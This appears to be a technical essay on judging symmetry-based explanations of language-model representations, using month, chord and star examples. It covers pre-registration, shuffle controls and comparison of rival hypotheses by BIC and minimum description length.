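3. Transfer the result of "one month after February" and "seven months after August" into a plain sum. Both answers are March, so after a rotation they should have the same effect. If the sums come out as 3 and 15, the model has kept a total that a twelve-month cycle cannot contain. As a control, use "five months after October", which also has a total of 15 and should match the second question under either account.

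4. Turn only the plane with a period of twelve months by 30 degrees, leaving the rest of the vector as it was. Every answer should move forward by one month. Compare this with equally large pushes in random directions and with changes to the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10. If only the decimal circles move the answer as predicted, the model is not using the twelve-month circle to add.

5. Remove the twelve-month plane and measure accuracy, then keep that plane and average out everything else. If the model does as well without the plane, it doesn't need it, although it may have a second copy elsewhere. If it fails when only the plane remains, the plane is not sufficient. Decide beforehand how large a loss would count, and remove random planes with the same variance for comparison.

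## Recognising when a relaxed symmetry could explain anything

Any table of numbers can be described as "roughly symmetric, with some breaking", so that description need not predict anything. A more specific claim, such as that each month is rotated 30 degrees from the previous one, makes predictions that an experiment can contradict.

### Where all 78 numbers go

The invariant part of the months' table takes up seven of its 78 free numbers. The remainder is a list of deviations for each separation, and a Fourier transform sorts each list into waves around the year:

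$$M^*=\Pi M^*+E_1+E_2+\dots+E_6$$

Here *E_q* contains all the deviations with wavenumber *q*. Each separation from zero to five months has twelve pairs. A separation of six months has only six, because January–July and July–January are the same pair, so the list for that separation can contain only even wavenumbers.

| Wavenumber | 0 (invariant part) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
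| Free numbers | 7 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 7 | 78 |

The seven parts together account for all 78 numbers, so any table can be described this way. An analyst could list twelve animals alphabetically, call the first part of their table a cyclic symmetry, and call the other six parts symmetry breaking. The same is true of any other finite group, with its irreducible representations in place of the waves.

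A claim of relaxed symmetry rules something out only if it limits the size of the breaking, its pattern, or both. Even random numbers have an invariant part that explains a little of their variation, so a claim that sets no limit on the size of the breaking also fits pure noise. Gell-Mann and Okubo limited the pattern instead, by assuming that the breaking belongs to a single irreducible representation.

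Philosophers have a similar complaint about Curie's principle that the symmetries of a cause reappear in its effects. Norton (2016), in *Curie's Truism*, argues that the principle is empty until someone specifies what counts as the cause. For example, the initial motion of a body thrown horizontally is symmetric around its direction of travel, but its path bends downwards, which seems to violate the principle. Including the gravitational field in the cause removes the violation. That addition is correct, but someone could also save the principle by adding something incorrect. Norton also points out that an asymmetry can belong to a law rather than the cause, as with the weak nuclear force, which distinguishes left from right.

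One can explain a distorted circle by assuming an unseen bias in the training text, much as a gravitational field explains why up differs from down. This is reasonable if one can measure the bias separately, for example by counting how often "may" is a verb rather than the month. Otherwise the asymmetry might just as well come from the learner, for instance from how it splits words into tokens.

### The analyst's choices

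Even a strict limit on the size of the breaking is weak if the analyst decides what to measure after seeing the data.

Naming a group doesn't specify how it acts. For example, musicians have two ways of rearranging the 24 major and minor chords, and both form the same abstract group. One transposes and inverts chords, while the other, called PLR, combines moves between chords that share two notes. Each allows 19 free numbers in the chord table. When Storan and colleagues scored both on Bach's chorales, transposition and inversion explained 82 per cent of the variance and PLR explained 44 per cent. Someone who had predicted only the abstract group could have claimed whichever score was higher.

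Besides the group, the analyst chooses the order of the words, the text, the layer of the model and the subspace. With three options for each of these five choices, there are 243 possible analyses, and about 12 would pass a test at the 5 per cent level by chance. Gelman and Loken (2013) point out in *The garden of forking paths* that even a single analysis has this problem if different data would have led the researcher to a different one.

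Finally, the analyst chooses how to explain a poor fit. Sampling noise, a second meaning, word frequency and tokenisation all distort some real families, so the analyst can plausibly blame any of them for a poor fit in any family.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured the effect of such choices in circuit discovery, a neighbouring field that looks for the connections in a network that produce a given behaviour. The study covered one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and location. Pairs of combinations gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common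 in the late layers.

Standardising the measure of a circuit's success, which was the most influential setting, reduced the disagreement only to 59 per cent. The circuits still contained information, because among circuits of equal size the disagreement was 27 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for random sets of connections. Nobody appears to have tested symmetry explanations, which involve different choices, across a similar grid of settings.

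### Ten million orders for twelve words

The effect of choosing the order of the words is easier to calculate. There are 12! = 479,001,600 ways to put twelve words in twelve places round a cycle, but many give the same score. Starting elsewhere or going round the other way changes no separation, which accounts for a factor of 24. Moving the word in place *m* to place 5*m* (counting round the cycle) swaps separations one and five and leaves the others alone. The pairs therefore still form the same classes, which gives another factor of two. (The notes of the chromatic scale and the circle of fifths are related in this way.) The number of orders that can score differently is

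$$\frac{12!}{48}=9{,}979{,}200$$

Suppose the 66 entries for pairs of different words are independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve. These entries exclude the diagonal because it would inflate the score.

| R² to reach | Chance for one order fixed in advance | Average number of orders that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 1,800 | 5,400 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 127,000 | 79 |
| 0.45 | 1 in 1.5 million | 7 |
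| 0.5 | 1 in 22 million | 0.45 |

An R² of 0.4 would be strong evidence if the order had been fixed in advance, but it is unremarkable as the best result from ten million orders. The calendar fixes the order of the months, so this objection doesn't apply to them. It would apply to a proposed circle of emotions or professions, especially if the analyst took the order from the model's own principal components.

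An analyst who searches for the word order that makes a table look most cyclic should compare the best score with those found after shuffling the table's entries among the pairs of words, repeating the search after each shuffle. Shuffling the word labels does not help, because a search through every order finds the same best score whatever the labels. Choosing the order on one half of the text and testing it on the other keeps chance fluctuations from carrying over, but it is not enough. A stable table with no cyclic structure also has a best order, which will score about as well on both halves.

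### A sphere of stars

Using the night sky avoids this problem because astronomers had mapped the stars before anyone trained a language model. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, the 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They fitted a linear map from the eight leading principal components of the activations to positions on a sphere, leaving out one object at a time and using the map to predict its position.

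In six models, the map at its best explained 65 to 85 per cent of the variance in position, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guesses. The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, where the map did much worse.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich also tested two rival arrangements. The first was a flat chart, which would put stars far apart if they were on either side of the line where the sky's equivalent of longitude jumps from 360 degrees to 0. The leading components showed no sign of this gap. In the second, a star's distance from the centre of the model's sphere would follow its real distance from Earth, but it did not do so consistently.

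Storan and colleagues reanalysed these activations. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them, the leading patterns should be *spherical harmonics*, the sphere's counterpart of sine and cosine waves. There are three of degree 1, which are the three coordinates of a point on the sphere, then five of degree 2 and seven of degree 3. The original study had found the degree-1 patterns, and the theory also predicted the others.

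In Mistral Large 2, the first four principal components had degree 1 and the next four had degree 2, followed by degree 3. The average cosine between predicted and measured vectors was 0.92 for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2. Shuffling the objects' positions lowered these averages to 0.12 and 0.17. Storan and colleagues report harmonics in the predicted order in five of the seven models, with Mixtral-8x22B borderline and gpt-oss-120b a clear outlier. The angle between objects explained 40 to 58 per cent of the variation in similarity in those five models, 24 per cent in Mixtral and 7 per cent in gpt-oss-120b.

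### Which choices could have produced the sphere

The choice of layer and subspace is very unlikely to explain the result in Mistral. Storan and colleagues used the layer from which a linear map could best recover the positions, and searched the first four components for the three-dimensional subspace that best matched degree 1. They repeated the subspace search for every shuffle, but apparently did not choose the layer again each time. Even so, 95 per cent of shuffles scored below 0.17, and picking the best of 89 layers would not raise that close to 0.92.

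The phrase "in the predicted order" is more flexible. The exact prediction is three components of degree 1 followed by five of degree 2, and none of the seven models has that sequence. The first seven components of the borderline model, Mixtral, have the same degrees as those of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, two of the five successes. Storan and colleagues give no numerical cut-off, so the count of five depends partly on judgement.

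They attribute the extra degree-1 component to a direction that separates stars from constellations. Independent evidence supports this explanation, since Berdnikov and Liokumovich had already found that prompts containing the word "constellation" land on the constellation side of this direction even when the object is a star. However, such a direction is not a harmonic. It has a degree only because the method assigns every component its best-fitting degree, however poor the fit. One could test the explanation by subtracting the average star from the stars and the average constellation from the constellations, which should leave exactly three components of degree 1.

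The prompts are a larger concern. Berdnikov and Liokumovich started with more varied prompts and kept the kinds that worked better, which ask what is nearest and mention the night sky. With generic prompts such as "the temperature of X is", the eight leading components contained almost no trace of the sphere. They also recorded activations at the last token, just before the model would name a neighbour. Two objects with the same neighbours have the same likely answers, so their activations could be similar even if the model has no general map of the sky. The finding therefore applies to models answering questions about proximity. The prompts are less likely to have inflated the degree-2 result, because nobody selected them for it.

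The outlier, gpt-oss-120b, does not lack the information, since it places more than 70 per cent of the objects within one degree when asked directly for coordinates. Berdnikov and Liokumovich suspected that their raw prompts did not suit a model trained on a special conversation format. When they tried that format, the positions became even harder to recover, so they left the exception unexplained.

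### Four books out of twenty-four

The link to word counts is weaker than the evidence from activations. Storan and colleagues tested it on the four stargazing guides described earlier, which they had picked from 24 books because M* correlated in them with the cosine of the angle between objects. That cosine is the dot product of the two objects' positions on the sphere, which is the table that the three degree-1 harmonics produce, so they had selected the books for the pattern they went on to report.

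*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* warns that using the same data to choose an analysis and to run it, which it calls double dipping, distorts the results.

That 2009 paper concerns brain research, but the same problem arises here. The books' average cosine for degree 1 was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions, but the selection of books was not repeated for each shuffle.

Selection cannot explain the whole result, because two of the four books passed with p-values below 0.004. Among 24 unrelated books, two or more p-values that low would occur by chance less than once in 200 tries. The degree-2 patterns are also a fairer test, because the criterion does not directly favour them. Their cosine was 0.39, only just above the shuffles' 95th percentile of 0.35.

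Storan and colleagues attribute the weaker fit in the books to the books' small size. Their simulation of exactly symmetric data supports this, but its scores varied so widely that almost any result better than chance would have been compatible with symmetry. More text would test the explanation. If it is right, even a few times as much text should raise the score noticeably, though matching Mistral would take roughly 4 to 8 million words of star guides, and all 24 books together have only about 1.6 million.

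More text could explain why the sphere is sharper in language models, but the models may also have learned positions from tables of coordinates. Most of the models that Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked could reproduce such coordinates accurately.

### Smoothness or symmetry

If the real star positions fit the activations better than shuffled ones, the activations are related to the sky, but not necessarily symmetric under rotation. *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps* (Bazinet, Liu and Misic, 2025) describes a similar problem in neuroscience. Neighbouring parts of the brain tend to be alike, so unrelated brain maps often correlate, and tests that ignore this produce false positives. Shuffling the stars breaks up every neighbourhood, so the real positions would fit better even if a model packed the northern stars tightly together and spread the southern ones out.

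Neuroscientists often rotate a whole map, which keeps neighbours together, instead of shuffling it. That would not help here because rotation is the symmetry under test, so a rotated sky should fit about as well as the real one.

The order of the harmonics has the same weakness. In many species, genetic similarity fades with geographical distance. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) report in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* that this fading creates periodic patterns in maps of principal components, which obscure the traces of particular migrations. Likewise, if similarity fades smoothly across the sky, slow patterns should generally come before fast ones, even if similarity fades faster in some regions than in others.

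Under rotational symmetry, two stars 30 degrees apart must be as similar in the northern sky as in the southern sky. In Mistral, the angle between two stars explains about half of the variation in their similarity. An analyst could check whether the other half depends on where in the sky the pair lies.

### Commitments to make before looking

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recommends explanations that are hard to vary, meaning one cannot easily modify them to fit contrary evidence. It also distinguishes an explanation's success on the data it was fitted to from its success on new data. A relaxed symmetry becomes hard to vary when the analyst fixes the choices in advance. Mahale did this by registering the thresholds, drafting an abstract for each outcome and keeping a dated list of every deviation from the plan.

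The plan should also include running the same analysis on a system that cannot contain the structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using a network with random weights, because many methods find plausible patterns even there. Shuffling the labels cannot replace this test. Ursa Major and Ursa Minor share a word and are close together in the sky, so even an untrained network might give them similar vectors, and shuffling would remove that match instead of revealing its cause.

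For a repeat of the sky study on new models, the commitments could be:

| Choice | Commitment | Outcome that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Group and action | Similarity depends on angle alone | Pairs at the same angle are consistently more alike in one part of the sky |
| Objects and positions | Stars only, at their catalogue positions | Shuffled positions fit as well |
| Prompts | Proximity prompts written before any testing | The new prompts give no readable sphere |
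| Layer | Chosen using half of the stars | The map fails on the other half |
| Subspace | The first three principal components have degree 1 and the next five degree 2 | Another sequence appears in most models |
| Size of the breaking | Angle explains at least 40 per cent of the variation in similarity | It explains less in most models |
| Pattern of the breaking | The remainder follows how often texts mention each star | Mention counts do not predict the remainder |
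| Text | All the star guides on a new list, with none dropped | Their score is no better than that of shuffled positions |
| Explanation for a poor fit | Four times as much text raises the score as far as the simulation predicts | The score stays the same |
| Role of training | The sphere is absent from a network with random weights | The random network scores about as well |

The numbers are debatable, but the analyst has to choose them before seeing the new activations. If a commitment fails, the analyst can still revise the hypothesis, for example by allowing similarity to fade faster near the celestial poles. The analyst then has to test the revision on other models or text, because the data that prompted it cannot count as evidence for it.

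## Comparing symmetry explanations with rivals by fit and description length

We can use a threshold set in advance to reject an explanation, but not to choose between two that both pass. R² is not a fair way to choose either, because a relaxed version of a symmetry hypothesis has more free parameters and never fits worse. Choosing by R² therefore always favours giving up symmetry. A fair comparison has to penalise the extra parameters. Bach's chords are a good test case because Storan and colleagues tested eight hypotheses on the same table.

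### Eight hypotheses about 24 chords

The table comes from 24,374 chords in 371 chorales. Two chords count as occurring together if they are at most three places apart. The 24 major and minor chords give 300 entries that could all differ, 276 for pairs of different chords and 24 on the diagonal. Each hypothesis specifies which entries should be equal.

| Hypothesis | Free numbers | R² | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
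| Transposition and inversion (the dihedral group) | 19 | 0.822 | −409 |
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 | −383 |
| One cycle of 24, alternating major and minor | 13 | 0.699 | −286 |
| One cycle of 12, each major merged with its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 | −260 |
| The dihedral group with similar operations merged | 9 | 0.435 | −120 |
| Separate cycles for major and minor | 15 | 0.440 | −88 |
| The PLR group | 19 | 0.442 | −67 |
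| No symmetry | 300 | 1 | undefined |

Storan and colleagues did not calculate the last column. It applies a formula derived below to their published figures, and lower values are better.

The first two rows differ only in whether inversion is included as a symmetry. If transposition is the only symmetry, pairs of major chords need seven numbers, one for each separation from zero to six semitones. Pairs of minor chords need another seven, and pairs of one major and one minor chord need twelve. Inversion exchanges major and minor, so including it makes the two sets of seven equal. Dropping inversion therefore adds seven free numbers but raises R² by only 0.008.

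Two of the losing hypotheses, the cycle of 24 and the merged cycle of 12, had an advantage because they were based on how the chords were arranged in a plot of the embeddings.

### Predicting chorales left out of the fit

Another way to penalize flexibility is to test each hypothesis on new data. Storan and colleagues randomly split the chorales into two halves ten times. Each time, they averaged the table from one half as each hypothesis required, then used the result to predict the six leading dimensions of the chord vectors from the other half, aligning each plane as they had for the months.

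The table with no symmetry predicted best, but only slightly better than both transposition hypotheses. Some of the irregularities in one half of the chorales must therefore recur in the other half, which makes them real departures from symmetry. With about 185 chorales to learn from, keeping them improves prediction.

The result reverses with less data. In a second test, half of the chorales were a fixed test set, and the training sets were samples of increasing size from the other half. With 12 training chorales, or about 800 chords, the dihedral hypothesis had the highest average cosine with the test vectors, 0.892, and more data barely improved it. The table with no symmetry reached that value only with about 50 chorales.

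That is a fourfold saving in data, although the dihedral hypothesis pools about sixteen entries into each free number. The saving is probably smaller than sixteenfold because the leading eigenvectors already average out much of the noise and the unconstrained table can also fit the real irregularities.

### Bits for the hypothesis and bits for its errors

The *minimum description length* principle uses description length to measure both how well a hypothesis fits the data and how much freedom it has. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* presents this as a way of treating learning as data compression. In the simplest form, the two-part code, the first part describes the hypothesis, including the values of its free parameters, and the second describes whatever the hypothesis fails to predict. The best hypothesis is the one that makes the total length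 shortest.

For a table of *n* entries and a hypothesis with *k* free numbers, the total in bits is approximately

$$\frac k2\log_2 n+\frac n2\log_2(1-R^2)+\text{constant}$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the free parameters. With *n* entries, one can estimate each parameter only to within about 1/√*n* of the spread of a single entry, so further digits would be wasted. Stating a parameter to that precision takes about ½ log₂ *n* bits, which is 4.1 bits for 300 entries. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the errors, assuming they are independent and follow a bell curve of fixed width. Halving the typical error saves one bit per entry.

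Multiplying by 2 ln 2, or 1.39, and dropping the constant gives the *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC:

$$\mathrm{BIC}=n\ln(1-R^2)+k\ln n$$

For the dihedral group, the errors contribute 300 ln 0.178 = −518 and the free numbers contribute 19 ln 300 = 108, for a total of −409. This is 26 lower than the total for transposition alone, a saving of about 19 bits. The dihedral hypothesis saves about 295 bits, or roughly one bit per entry, compared with coding each entry separately based only on the entries' overall spread.

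The formula fails for the table with no symmetry. This table leaves no error, so the logarithm is minus infinity and the formula would rank copying out the data above every explanation. Grünwald warns that the approximation requires *k* to stay fixed while *n* grows, and that it fails as *k* approaches *n*. Held-out data are a better test of this table.

### How far the ranking depends on the penalty

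The assumption of 300 independent, equal errors is weak, because entries for rare chords are noisier and all the entries for one chord share its count. The published R² also covers the full square of 576 entries, so it counts each pair of different chords twice and each diagonal entry once.

Changing *n* in the formula shows how much dependence between the entries matters. Among the seven hypotheses with a defined BIC, the dihedral group comes first for any *n* from about 70 to about 1,060. With fewer independent entries, the merged cycle of 12 would come first, and with more, transposition alone would. The dihedral group therefore stays first even with a good deal of dependence.

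The size of inversion's lead is less certain. Taken literally, a BIC difference of 26 means odds of about half a million to one in favour of inversion. Akaike's information criterion, which is designed for accurate prediction, adds a penalty of 2 for each free parameter instead of BIC's ln 300, or 5.7. With the smaller penalty, both transposition hypotheses score −480. The chords fit a symmetry between major and minor well, but we can't conclude from these figures that the symmetry is exact.

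Crystallographers face the same choice when they assign a symmetry group to a noisy image of a repeating pattern. Moeck (2021) explains in *Information-theoretic symmetry classifications of crystal patterns in the presence of noise* that a less symmetric model always deviates less from the image than a more symmetric model that is a special case of it. He therefore uses a geometric version of Akaike's criterion. *Objective, Probabilistic, and Generalized Noise Level Dependent Classifications* (2020) describes the procedure, which starts from the best-fitting group of low symmetry and moves to a more symmetric one if the misfit grows by less than the criterion's penalty falls. The procedure cannot start from a model whose only symmetry is repetition, because that model has zero misfit, like the unconstrained chord table.

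### The price of a breaking term

The same formula gives a price for relaxing a symmetry. Adding *k* free numbers lowers the BIC only if they remove more than a share

$$1-n^{-k/n}$$

of the variance that the symmetric hypothesis leaves unexplained. For the chords, with 300 entries, one extra number must remove 1.9 per cent. A useless number would remove about 0.4 per cent on average, just by fitting noise.

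The months have only 78 entries, so breaking their symmetry is much more expensive:

| Addition to the months' symmetry | Extra numbers | Share it must remove | Share expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal break of wavenumber 2 | 2 | 11% | 3% |
| A frequency term for each month | 11 | 46% | 15% |
| Any break of wavenumber 2 | 14 | 54% | 20% |

In the second row, each month has its own number to account for some months being more common than others, and the entry for two months is the kernel's value plus both months' numbers. Only eleven of the twelve numbers are free, because raising all twelve equally is the same as raising the kernel. In text8, the kernel explains 87 per cent of the variance, and these numbers would have to bring the total to 93 per cent, removing almost half of the remaining error.

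Choices made after looking at the data also add to the description length. Picking the best of the six wavenumbers adds log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, which raises the threshold in the first row from 11 to 15 per cent. Choosing an order for twelve words adds about 23 bits, since roughly ten million orders can give different scores. A cycle whose order was fixed in advance gives a shorter description than a single average for all 66 pairs of different words once its R² exceeds 0.27. If the analyst searched for the order, R² must exceed 0.55. The best order for random numbers usually reaches an R² a little under 0.5, so the 23-bit penalty is about right.

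More text makes it easier to justify the extra numbers needed to describe a real break in the symmetry. The chorales contain about 44,000 pairs of major and minor chords within three places of each other, or about 150 for each entry of the table. If these were independent observations, giving a pair of chords its own free number would be justified when its count differed from the symmetric prediction by at least about 27 per cent. With four times as much music, a difference of about 14 per cent would be enough. This is consistent with the held-out tests, in which the symmetric model predicted better than its rival when fitted to a few chorales and slightly worse when fitted to many.

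### Rivals without a group

The simplest rival explanation that doesn't involve a group is that similarity is a smooth function of distance. For the months, this is a stricter form of the symmetry hypothesis, because any function of calendar distance is unchanged by all twelve shifts. An exponential kernel with a constant and a separate value for the diagonal has four free parameters, while the free kernel has seven. In text8, where the free kernel has an R² of 0.87, the exponential kernel would have the lower BIC if its R² were at least 0.85.

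Modell and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.97 between circular distance and distance along the curve for the dates of the year in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models. A cyclic symmetry with a smooth kernel predicts much the same curve, so this result does not favour either account.

Description length also helps in choosing a scale for years. In GPT-2, a logarithmic scale fit the data, while equal calendar intervals did not. If Modell and colleagues had picked the logarithm from, say, eight candidate scales, specifying that choice would add three bits to the description, which is little for such an improvement in fit. Using the measured positions along the curve as the scale would always fit, but it would add 98 free numbers and more than 300 bits.

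Counting free parameters can be a misleading measure of a hypothesis's complexity when the parameters enter a formula nonlinearly, as the decay length of an exponential does. Grünwald describes a simulation comparing Fechner's and Stevens's laws, which both relate the physical strength of a stimulus to its perceived strength using two free parameters. Although all the data came from Fechner's law, Stevens's law fitted better in 67 per cent of the samples because it can produce more curve shapes. The averages in the group hypotheses enter linearly, so counting parameters is a fairer measure for them.

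A latent variable, such as the time of year, is a more serious rival because it covers more data. Suppose 100 seasonal words each have a favourite time and a strength. Their table has 5,050 entries, and the 200 parameters shorten the total description if they explain at least about 29 per cent of its variance. The symmetry of the twelve months applies to only 78 of those entries, so comparing the two explanations on the months alone would leave out the latent variable's main advantage.

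The last rival is a low-rank fit, which keeps the table's leading eigenvectors, whatever they are. For 24 chords, a fit of rank *r* has 24*r* − *r*(*r* − 1)/2 free numbers. To match the dihedral group's BIC, it would need an R² of 0.895 at rank 2, 0.954 at rank 4 and 0.978 at rank 6. Storan and colleagues did not include such fits among their hypotheses. Low rank and symmetry can also be combined. A table for the months with only the constant pattern and the first two wavenumbers has rank 5 but only three free numbers, because symmetry fixes its eigenvectors. An arbitrary table of rank 5 has 50.

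### Letting the data choose the group

*Model selection in the space of Gaussian models invariant by symmetry* (Graczyk, Ishi and colleagues, 2020) searches through the possible symmetry groups for the covariance table of a set of variables, instead of testing a short list. It compares groups by their *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the data averaged over all the tables that a group allows, weighted by a prior. A group that allows many different tables spreads the prior weight across them, so the marginal likelihood penalizes flexibility without a separate term. BIC approximates the marginal likelihood for large samples.

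Graczyk and colleagues found exact formulas for the averages. Their algorithm moves at random from group to group, favouring those with higher marginal likelihood. For large problems they search only cyclic groups, and they give an example with 100 variables. *Learning Permutation Symmetry of a Gaussian Vector with gips in R* (Chojecki, Morgen and Kołodziejek, 2023) presents free software for the method.

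An analyst could apply the method to a language model by treating each dimension of the activations as one sample of twelve numbers, one for each month. If the method ranked the calendar's cycle highest, that result would not depend on the analyst having chosen the order of the months. However, the method assumes independent samples, and activation dimensions are not independent. It also cannot distinguish between groups that allow the same tables. For example, the twelve shifts, with or without reflections, make a symmetric table depend only on the separation between months, so the data cannot favour either group.

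### Description length in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers already use description length, though for other purposes. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a code for sending a model's activations. For each token, one sends which dictionary entries are active and how strongly. If *L* of *D* entries are active and each strength takes *B* bits, the cost is about

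$$L\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 of 25,000 entries active and 7 bits per strength, the description takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

The paper also considers a dictionary with one entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens, and gives its description length as 13,993 bits. That figure multiplies the 7 bits for the entry's strength by the 1,999 bits needed to name the entry, whereas the paper's own formula adds them and gives 2,006. The ordinary autoencoder still has the shorter description at 7 bits per strength, but above about 16 bits the passage dictionary's would be shorter. The comparison leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, which is the part of a two-part code that should penalize such a hypothesis.

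Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders with equal reconstruction error on handwritten digits. The one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser autoencoders had features close to whole digits from the training set, and denser ones had small fragments.

Describing the months as a ring would barely change this measure. Naming one of twelve equally common months takes 3.6 bits whether the dictionary has twelve separate entries or one plane with twelve known positions. The ring saves bits only in the dictionary, where a perfect circle needs two directions instead of twelve. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the dictionary as a fixed length that becomes negligible with enough data, but for a symmetry hypothesis that length is the main thing to compare.

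Mechanisms, too, have description lengths. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's weights into components that sum to the original weights, and train them so that each input needs as few components as possible and each component is as simple as possible. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, but it needs to use less computation and be less sensitive to hyperparameters before it can handle larger models. Applied to Llama's calendar arithmetic, it should in principle favor one addition mechanism shared by months, hours and plain sums over a separate mechanism for each.

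Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be hard to vary, and they define this in a similar way. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score, which is the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. When both terms are in the same units, this score is the negative of the two-part description length. Because the definition considers only small edits, two incompatible explanations can both be hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case in which two research teams reached incompatible explanations of how the same network composes group elements. Choosing between such explanations requires comparing their total scores.

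### Whose code?

All these totals depend on the code. Grünwald notes that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, however long the data. But for a table of 78 numbers, a constant of a few dozen bits can decide the result. A code with the calendar built in needs no extra bits to specify the order of the months, while one without it may need 23. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define description length relative to background knowledge, which justifies leaving the calendar out of the total. They also regard the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question.

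The *prequential* code doesn't require choosing a precision for each free number. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as predicting the data block by block, using a model trained only on the earlier blocks, and adding up the errors. A flexible hypothesis predicts the first blocks badly, which lengthens its code. The data-efficiency test on Bach is close to this. It would give a description length if each hypothesis assigned probabilities to the chords in the next chorale and every chorale counted once.

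### A test for features in a language model

The main studies of months, years, numbers and stars in language models do not compare relaxed symmetries with their rivals by fit and description length, though other work may have. The comparison on Bach used word-embedding statistics, and none of its symmetry hypotheses included a breaking term.

For the months, an analyst could replace M* with the table of dot products between centred activations. Centring leaves 66 free numbers and exact symmetry reduces these to six, so each breaking term would have to remove about 6 per cent of the remaining variance. The same prompt always produces the same activations in a model, so the variation to average over comes from the wording of the prompts. The analyst could fit exact symmetry, symmetry with a break of wavenumber 2, a low-rank table and an unconstrained table to one prompt, then two, four, eight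 and so on, and score each on held-out prompts. If the break is real, symmetry with the break should overtake exact symmetry as prompts are added. To be worth using, it should also need fewer prompts than the unconstrained table to reach the same score.
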